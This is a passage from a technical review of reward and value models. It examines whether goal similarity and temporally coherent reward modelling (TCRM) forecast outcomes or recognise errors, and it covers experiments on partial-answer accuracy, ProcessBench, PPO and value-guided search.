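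The tests on program code suggest that the representations recognise what is already written more than they predict what comes next. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. Shuffling the lines lowered the value most, by about one standard deviation. Replacing variable names with single letters lowered it by about 0.7 standard deviations, although consistent renaming doesn't make a program less correct. Real bugs were harder to distinguish from correct code. The axis therefore seems to respond more to how orderly the code looks than to whether it will run.

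Other results can't come from recognising flaws in an answer, because they were measured before the answer began. On 55,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, the value before the first word of the reply was low for questions such as "is Taiwan China?" and high for requests to extract data in a fixed format. Without success rates for these prompts, we can't tell whether the values forecast how well the reply would go or reflect a learned reaction to the type of request.

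Jiang and colleagues showed that the direction affects what the model does, which probes alone can't establish. Adding it to the model's representations made the model more likely to say that a half-finished AIME solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

Another experiment is a reason to be cautious about calling such a signal a forecast. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. That word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When they told 20 of these models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they do when the value is artificially high. A word with no bearing on whether a program works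 had apparently made the models more confident. Preference training could leave similar associations in a reward model, so that its goal similarity would rise for features that were merely common in preferred answers.

### Reading upcoming actions from gpt-oss-20b

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to recover an agent's next ten moves, which are more detailed than a single-number forecast of success. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to get around walls to reach a goal square on a grid given as text.

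Arghal and colleagues took the model's representations at three tokens, either just before it began to reason or just after it finished. They trained a small decoder on 3,000 routes to output all ten moves at once. This makes it harder for the decoder to do the planning itself, because it can't use its earlier guesses to fill in later moves.

The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time using representations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after it. Random guessing among four moves would give 25%. For longer sequences, the representations from before the reasoning did better, giving the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representations from the wider layout towards the immediate step.

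Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat here. If the goal lies below and to the right on an open grid, most sensible moves go down or right. Guessing between those two would be correct about half the time, and would get five moves in a row right about 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% when guessing among all four directions. The decoder may therefore need only a rough idea of where the agent and the goal are, which the same study shows the representations contain. To check whether the decoder was solving the grid itself, Arghal and colleagues also tried decoders with one and four layers. The largest was not consistently the best, which is some evidence that it wasn't, but even a small decoder could apply a simple rule such as moving toward the goal.

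They also tested whether the model uses this information by replacing its representations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. A decoder can therefore find information about upcoming moves in places where changing it doesn't affect those moves. This matters less for goal similarity than it would for activation steering, because filtering and guided decoding only need a signal that can be read, even if it has no effect on the model generating the text.

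### An experiment that would separate the two

A first test would need no new training. The language model would complete many unfinished solutions to the same problem, all cut at the same length, 64 times each. This would estimate a success rate of 50% to within about 6 points. Running or checking the code so far would then show whether it already contains a mistake. Two kinds of pairs of these unfinished solutions would be informative.

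| Pair of unfinished solutions | If similarity forecasts | If similarity recognises errors |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake in either, but different success rates | Higher for the better prospect | About equal |
| Equal success rates, but a mistake in one | About equal | Lower for the one with the mistake |

Using pairs from the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. The two success rates in a pair should not both be high, because even an ideal network's similarity reaches its maximum when about half of the training answers that begin with a text are good. A pair with rates of 60% and 90% might therefore show no difference even if the similarity is a forecast.

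This test is still ambiguous because a solution without a mistake may follow a clumsy plan, and it is debatable whether a low score for that plan reflects recognition or prediction. Removing the ambiguity requires identical text with different prospects. This takes two reward models, since a single one always gives the same similarity for the same prompt and text.

Both would learn from solutions to the same problems, but the solutions would come from writers with different habits. In the bakery example, the original writer chooses "68 × 12" a quarter of the time and recovers in 10% of those cases. A second writer could make the same mistake equally often but recover half the time. Researchers could produce the second writer's solutions by adding a correction to some of the original writer's faulty ones. In training sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, 5% of the solutions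 containing "68 × 12" would then be correct for the first writer and 20% for the second. By the earlier formula, the best similarity at that point is −1 for the first writer and $\log(3 \times 0.2/0.8)$, or about −0.29, for the second.

Both reward models would then receive the same unfinished solution, up to and including the "12". If goal similarity reflects errors already written, it should fall to about the same level in both. If it reflects what is likely to come next, it should fall less in the model trained on the writer who recovers, and the difference should grow as the recovery rate rises. With three training seeds for each writer, the experiment would take about 40 hours on the machine that Nath and colleagues used.

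## Reward models that forecast the final score instead of a goal

Temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), which Nikulkov developed at Meta, trains a reward model so that its score at every token predicts the score of the finished answer. TCRM judges half-finished answers much more accurately than an ordinary reward model does. Nath and colleagues do not train their reward model to predict how an answer will be scored, so whether goal similarity forecasts anything depends on what the representations happen to pick up from comparing good and bad answers. However, users of goal similarity can swap in a different goal state after training, whereas TCRM forecasts only the final score.

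### Two losses that turn the score into a forecast

TCRM keeps the usual architecture and the usual preference pairs. Write $r_k$ for the score at token $k$ and $K$ for the last token. For each answer, the method adds two losses:

$$L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2.$$

The lookahead loss pulls every earlier score towards the final one, and the smoothness loss pulls each score towards the next token's score. The stop-gradient operation, sg, treats the later score as a fixed target, so each loss adjusts only the earlier score. Nikulkov adds both losses to the preference ranking loss, with a weight of 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness.

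To see why the lookahead loss produces a forecast, take one unfinished text and let $Z$ be the final score of an answer that begins with it. $Z$ varies because the same beginning can continue in different ways. If the model gives the unfinished text a score $v$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-Z)^2\big] = \big(v-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

The variance does not depend on $v$, so the error is smallest when $v$ equals the expected final score.

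The smoothness loss reaches the same result one token at a time. At the second-to-last token, the best score is the expected final score. One token earlier, the best score is the average of those expectations, which is again the expected final score, and the same holds at every earlier token. The argument relies on the stop-gradient, without which training would also pull each score towards the previous one, and the best score would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

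Reinforcement learning has long used both kinds of target to train value functions. The Monte Carlo method compares a prediction with the final result, and temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction. In TCRM, the final result is the reward model's own score rather than a true reward, which preference data don't contain. If the model overrates long answers, TCRM trains it to forecast those inflated scores.

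### A three-token example

In this simplified example, the bakery solution has three tokens: "68 ×", a number and the total. The reward model gives every correct solution a final score of 2 and every incorrect one −2. For one correct solution, the scores at the three tokens are currently 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. The lookahead loss is (0.2 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 4.24, and the smoothness loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 1.64. After weighting, the two losses add 0.042 + 0.164 = 0.206 to the ranking loss.

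This solution raises the first two scores. But incorrect solutions also begin with "68 ×", and they lower the score at that token towards −2, so it settles at the average. The table shows the best scores for the earlier training set, in which half the solutions are correct. The last column gives the best goal similarity for the same texts, from the derivation for the contrastive objective.

| Text so far | Share of correct solutions | Best TCRM score | Best goal similarity |
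|---|---|---|---|
| 68 × | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 68 × 3 | 79% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 68 × 12 | 5% | −1.8 | −1 |

Writing the correct number raises the forecast from 0 to 1.2 but leaves an ideal goal similarity unchanged at 1. TCRM can therefore distinguish a text with even odds from a promising one, which helps when choosing between two continuations that both look acceptable.

These methods all give the wrong expected final score because they train on equal numbers of good and bad answers. The original writer got 70% of its solutions right, so the expected score at "68 ×" should be 0.8, but this training gives 0.

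### Accuracy from half an answer

Nikulkov trained reward models on a public collection of roughly 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. He measured how often each model scored the better answer higher when given only the first half of each answer and when given the whole answers. He also trained models with two rival methods on the same data.

ImplicitPRM, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no score head. It trains a language model on preference pairs and derives the score from how much training changed the probability of the text:

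$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the same model before training. Each token adds a separate term. For example, if training lowers the probability of "12" after "68 ×" from 0.25 to 0.10, that token adds $\beta\log 0.4$, or $-0.92\beta$.

Maystre and colleagues designed TC-λ (2025) for classifying texts. It pulls each score towards an average of later scores that gives nearer tokens more weight. In Nikulkov's version, the weight shrinks by 5% per token, so the next 20 tokens carry nearly two thirds of the total weight.

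Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy from half an answer, then from the whole answer.

| Language model | Ordinary | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 52.6 / 84.0 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 71.7 / 92.3 | 84.7 / 92.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 / 93.2 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 93.6 |
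| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | not reported | 88.9 / 93.6 |

The ordinary reward models judge whole answers well, but their accuracy on half-answers is close to chance. Rashid and colleagues proved that the ranking loss permits this. TCRM raises half-answer accuracy by 34 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 29 points on Qwen3 32B, with almost no change on whole answers.

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so a reward model can't raise this accuracy by detecting easy prompts. It can do so by detecting flaws already present in the first half of an answer. If the two answers come from different writers, it could also detect the better writer's style. The gains therefore show that the scores of unfinished answers have become informative, but not how much of that information is a forecast.

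TCRM appears to improve with model size, but the two larger models also received twice as many weight updates, because Nikulkov trained them on batches of 16 pairs instead of the 32 used for models up to 8 billion parameters. This may partly explain the jump from 74.3% to 88.7% between Qwen3 8B and 14B, so comparisons within a row are safer.

ImplicitPRM is the most accurate on half-answers for the smallest models, but its accuracy levels off just below 80%. On whole answers it is 6 to 11 points less accurate than the ordinary model. Razin and colleagues offer an explanation from their study of complete answers. Reward models of this kind depend more on the exact tokens, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase and can lower it. In their study, these models did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better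 when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The weights of the two losses also matter. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining the losses gave higher accuracy on half-answers than using the lookahead loss alone at its usual weight (77.9%) or the smoothness loss alone (61.1%). Raising the lookahead weight to a hundred times its usual value lowered accuracy on whole answers from 92.6% to 72.8%.

Nikulkov says he uses the stop-gradient partly because accuracy on whole answers falls faster without it. His tables show the opposite for the lookahead loss at every weight from 0.03 upwards. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy is 90.8% without the stop-gradient and 88.3% with it. The two captions may have been swapped.

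Learning to forecast did little to improve how the reward models scored whole answers like those in the training data. On RewardBench 2, which is less like that data, TCRM raised the scores of three of the smaller Qwen models by 5.8 to 8.5 points, but changed those of the three strongest models by −1.1 to +1.0 points. The contrastive loss showed the opposite pattern on mathematics problems, so a general benefit from forecasting does not explain that loss's gains well.

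### How close the scores come to expectations

The proof applies to a perfect minimiser, and Nikulkov tested how close a trained model gets. The prediction error shrinks steadily along an answer but doesn't reach zero before the end. The score often jumps at the end-of-text marker, because until then the answer could still get better or worse.

He also found that early scores are too low for preferred answers and too high for dispreferred ones, but even the best forecast makes these errors. In the bakery example, the best forecast at "68 ×" is 0, which is 2 points too low for solutions that end correctly and 2 points too high for the rest. To detect a real bias, one has to average the errors over both groups.

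The most informative test checks whether the remaining error, the final score minus the forecast, is correlated with the forecast. If the forecasts were true expectations, there would be no correlation. The correlation is positive, so high forecasts tend to precede even higher final scores and low forecasts even lower ones. The forecasts are not extreme enough. For example, the model might predict 1.0 for texts whose final scores average 1.3. Nikulkov concludes that the forecasts are only approximate expectations. This does no harm when choosing between two continuations, as long as their order is right, but it would matter for a fixed stopping threshold.

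In some of the printed examples, the scores look like forecasts. When the answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" continues from "Rome" to "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score falls, then partly recovers once the true nickname is complete. The fall comes before anything false could have appeared, so it could reflect a predicted risk of a mistake. But the model may just penalize padding, since it also lowers the score for the opening words of "It is Rome".

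### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) tests how well models locate faulty steps in solutions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so accuracies of 60% and 36% give an F1 of 45. A model can't do well by flagging every solution, because it would get all the correct ones wrong.

For this test, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with TCRM on the reasoning data that ImplicitPRM used. The labels indicate only whether the final answer is correct. The program flags a step as wrong if the score drops by more than a threshold between the start and end of the step.

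| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, 8B | Final answer | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8B | Final answer | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Each step | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Each step | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

TCRM's 1.7-point lead over ImplicitPRM comes mainly from OlympiadBench, and ImplicitPRM is better on GSM8K. The best models trained on step labels score far higher than both. Size doesn't explain the gap, since even the one with 7 billion parameters reaches 73.5. Training data also matters for TCRM, since the version trained on general preference pairs scored only 23.7.

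ProcessBench measures how well a model recognizes errors, so it is an imperfect test of forecasting. A true value function should fall only slightly at a mistake that the writer will probably correct, and it should fall at a correct step that commits the solution to a hopeless plan. Both behaviors would lower its score on ProcessBench. Some of the gap between TCRM and the models with step labels could arise because they measure different things, but a gap of almost 30 points probably also means that TCRM has much poorer information about where errors occur.

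### One model for reward and value in PPO

In PPO, a TCRM can serve as both the reward model and the value model. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and compared two ways of saving resources against ordinary PPO.

| Setup | Peak GPU memory | Time per training step | How he compared the trained language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen TCRM as value model | −27% | −19% | Scores from a separate reward model |
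| TCRM with a small trainable add-on | −27% | +2% | The same scores, and a language-model judge |

The judge preferred answers from the version with the add-on in 33.7% of 1,000 comparisons and answers from ordinary PPO in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the answers. Given the sampling error, the true difference could be up to about 5 points in either direction. This evidence for equal judged quality is for the add-on version, which saves memory but not time. For the frozen version, which saves both, Nikulkov reports comparable scores from the separate reward model.

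The frozen version still provides some evidence about forecasting. Its value estimates come from preference data by other writers, while PPO keeps changing the language model that writes the answers. Training would probably have suffered if those changes had made the estimates useless. An ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 steps to make accurate predictions.

### A number or a vector

TCRM learns one number per token, while the contrastive reward model shapes a vector of 4,096 entries. In principle, the vector can contain information about many properties of an answer, and a user can choose one by averaging a few examples. To make TCRM forecast another property, such as complexity, a developer would need preference pairs for complexity and a new training run. The vector's advantage is unproven in practice, because Nath and colleagues did not show that prototypes for different qualities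 have different effects.

TCRM has a clearer guarantee than the contrastive loss. When its added losses are minimized, each score equals the expected final score over the continuations in the training data. The similarity that minimizes the contrastive loss is only a truncated measure of how often such texts lead to preferred answers. Neither guarantee applies when the text comes from a different writer than the training data did.

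Goal similarity is more convenient than TCRM's scores for stopping weak solutions early, because TCRM's scores have no natural zero. With TCRM, a program could stop a solution when its score falls far enough below its starting level or below other attempts at the same problem, but this requires finding a suitable margin first.

The Helpful-Harmless dataset is the closest thing to a shared test. Nath and colleagues' contrastive model, based on Llama 3 8B, scored 70.5% on it. Nikulkov's ordinary model and TCRM, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher, at 72.2% and 72.5%. The language models differ, and the test pairs may too, so these scores aren't enough to rank the methods. But they suggest that the choice of language model and training setup can matter as much as the additional loss.

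On half-answers from this dataset, TCRM raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.1%, a much smaller gain than on the other preference pairs. Training the contrastive model on the same pairs and scoring the same half-answers would be a simple, direct way to compare the two methods.

### Steering by predicted value

Nikulkov did not use TCRM's scores to choose text during generation, so the evidence on steering comes from other value models. In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues trained one, which they called a prefix scorer, and tried two losses. One compares the prediction for an unfinished answer with the reward of the finished answer. The other compares the same prediction with the average prediction after the next token, weighted by the language model's probabilities. These closely resemble the lookahead and smoothness losses, but the prefix scorer is a separate model that learns from an existing reward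 model.

The forecast $V$ can then change the probability of each next token $z$ after text $s$:

$$\pi(z\mid s) \propto p(z\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,z)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the forecast influences generation. In the bakery example, $\lambda=2$ raises the probability of "3" from 0.75 to 0.94, because the value is 0.9 after "3" and 0.1 after "12".

Choosing between whole blocks worked better than changing single tokens. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing from 6 candidates per block gave about the same result as choosing from 50 complete answers. But for helpfulness and harmlessness, neither version of the prefix scorer matched choosing among complete answers. The scorers had lost some of the reward model's accuracy. On test pairs of finished answers, they picked the better one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

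Mudgal and colleagues also combined two forecasts during generation. Steering by helpfulness alone made answers longer, so they added a penalty for predicted length. This kept the length stable but reduced the gain in helpfulness. Changing the weights on the two forecasts required no retraining, but every property needed its own trained forecast. The method is therefore more flexible than TCRM's single fixed number, but less flexible than a goal state that anyone can assemble from examples.

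Rashid and colleagues used the same kind of formula with a reward model they had trained on partial answers. In theory, the difference between its scores for two unfinished answers gives the log-odds that a continuation of one will beat a continuation of the other, rather than the difference in their expected rewards.

ARGS, an earlier method, guides each token with a reward model trained only on whole answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, it reached an average reward of 1.57, while the new method reached 2.36. Part of that gap comes from how the methods pick tokens, since ARGS always takes the best-scoring one. When the new method did the same, it reached 2.06, so training on partial answers seems to account for more than half of the improvement.

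The gains were smaller elsewhere. On dialogue, the average reward was −0.88 for the new method and −0.97 for ARGS, with standard errors of about 0.19. Picking the best of ten complete answers raised the average to 0.17, but the new method often needs much less computation. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model a twentieth of its size, guidance added 47% to the computation, while writing ten answers instead of one adds 900%.

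### Value-guided search through long reasoning

Answers from reasoning models can run to more than 10,000 tokens, so a reliable forecast of the final score could save far more computation on them than on a short school problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model for such long answers.

1. For each of about 45,000 problems, models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions in total.
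2. The program cut each solution at four random points.
3. A small reasoning model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a complete ending from each cut.
4. Every token of the new ending received the label of the result, which was correct, incorrect or unfinished.

The value model predicts the label at each token. Under the standard classification loss, the best prediction equals the frequency of each label among endings from that point, so the predicted probability of "correct" is a value function. This model forecasts checked correctness, whereas TCRM forecasts a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues also used the same small model to write all the endings, so they know which model's continuations the predictions describe.

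During the search, the language model writes two versions of the next block of 4,096 tokens for each partial solution, and the program keeps those with the highest values. At the end, the finished solutions vote on the answer, each weighted by its value. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The language model that writes the solutions has 1.5 billion parameters, and each method has a budget of 256 solutions. (The abstract gives a budget of 64 for the best result, but the results table gives 256.)

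| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote with an ordinary reward model | 40.6% |
| Search with an ordinary reward model, then weighted vote | 42.3% |
| Weighted vote with the value model | 43.2% |
| Search with the value model, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

The value model raises accuracy 6.0 points above the majority vote. Weighting finished solutions, which requires no forecast, accounts for 3.5 of those points, and steering accounts for the other 2.5. Wang and colleagues checked the steering separately by choosing blocks at random while keeping the weighted vote, and accuracy was lower. The forecasts therefore help, but less than the 6.0-point gain suggests.

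Even the ordinary reward model gained 1.7 points from search. It had apparently learned something useful about partial solutions, although its loss doesn't constrain their scores. But the gain is small compared with the variation between repetitions, so it is weaker evidence than Nikulkov's large test on half-answers.

Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions, and 4,096 worked best at every budget. Solutions from the search averaged 11,219 tokens, so the value model made only two or three rounds of choices in a typical solution. Perhaps two short continuations are usually too similar in value for the model to rank them reliably. If so, the 52-token chunks that Nath and colleagues used would be a poor choice for long reasoning. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring so rarely also keeps the value model's compute below 1% of the compute used to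 generate the text.

The forecasts helped stronger language models less. Search raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 56.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 59.6% to 61.0% with a 14-billion-parameter model. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with a majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's solutions differ too much from those the value model learned from.

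### Forecasting outcomes described in words

All of these value models forecast a property that someone fixed before training. *Planning without Search* instead describes the goal in words, so it doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The method helps GPT-4 in tasks with many turns, such as persuading someone to donate to a charity. A small network receives the situation so far, the strategy GPT-4 is considering and a possible future situation, and estimates how likely that future is. A language model first summarises each of these three texts and turns it into a vector.

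Each training example pairs a situation from a recorded attempt with a goal, which is a random later situation from the same attempt. This is closer to the original task of Eysenbach and colleagues than the contrastive reward model is, because the network has to connect a situation with its particular future. Training also gives extra weight to better outcomes, so the estimates are skewed towards what happens if the agent continues well.

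Before each move, GPT-4 generates two good outcomes and two bad ones, and the network assigns a likelihood to each. In one printed example, GPT-4's initial plan is to tell a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. The network assigns a likelihood of 0.11 to the donor becoming interested and 0.58 to the donor remaining unconvinced. GPT-4 then switches to addressing the donor's doubts with financial reports.

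| Method | Successful purchases in a web shop | Wins at the game Avalon | Average simulated donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reasoning without the network | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Network that predicts only overall success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Network with described goals | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

At Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the best rival method won 42% of its games. The method with described goals led it by 5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 test runs per method. Its 22-point lead over the single-number version is unlikely to be chance, so something about the described goals helped.

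It is less clear that better forecasts were responsible. In the version with goals, GPT-4 also sees four written outcomes, and reasoning about what could go wrong may improve its plan even if the likelihoods are inaccurate. A control with the same four outcomes but random likelihoods would show whether accurate likelihoods matter. Removing the chance to revise the plan lowered the win rate to 28%, which fits either explanation. The method also needs a new network for each task, so goals can vary freely only within a task.

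*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures similarity to a goal, but replaces the learned vectors for whole situations with explicit descriptions. A language model lists the objects and their attributes in both the current situation and the goal. For the goal "put a hot mug in the cabinet", it lists a mug with two attributes, hot and in the cabinet. If the mug is hot but still on the table, the similarities for the two attributes might be 1.0 and 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.65.

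On 2,454 recorded attempts in five text-based environments, these rewards had 8% lower error than a language model asked to judge progress directly, and 60% lower error than an existing trained critic. The comparison also includes reward models each trained on a single environment, which transferred badly to others. The one trained on household tasks had an error of 0.212 on those tasks (a correlation of about 0.91 with true progress), but 0.618 on web shopping (a correlation of about 0.24).

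Such a reward measures how close the present situation is to the goal but doesn't forecast anything. When Shen and colleagues use it for planning, a separate world model predicts the result of each action, and they then compute how similar that result is to the goal. Goal similarity in a reward model has to use a single vector both to forecast the result and to measure how close it is to the goal.
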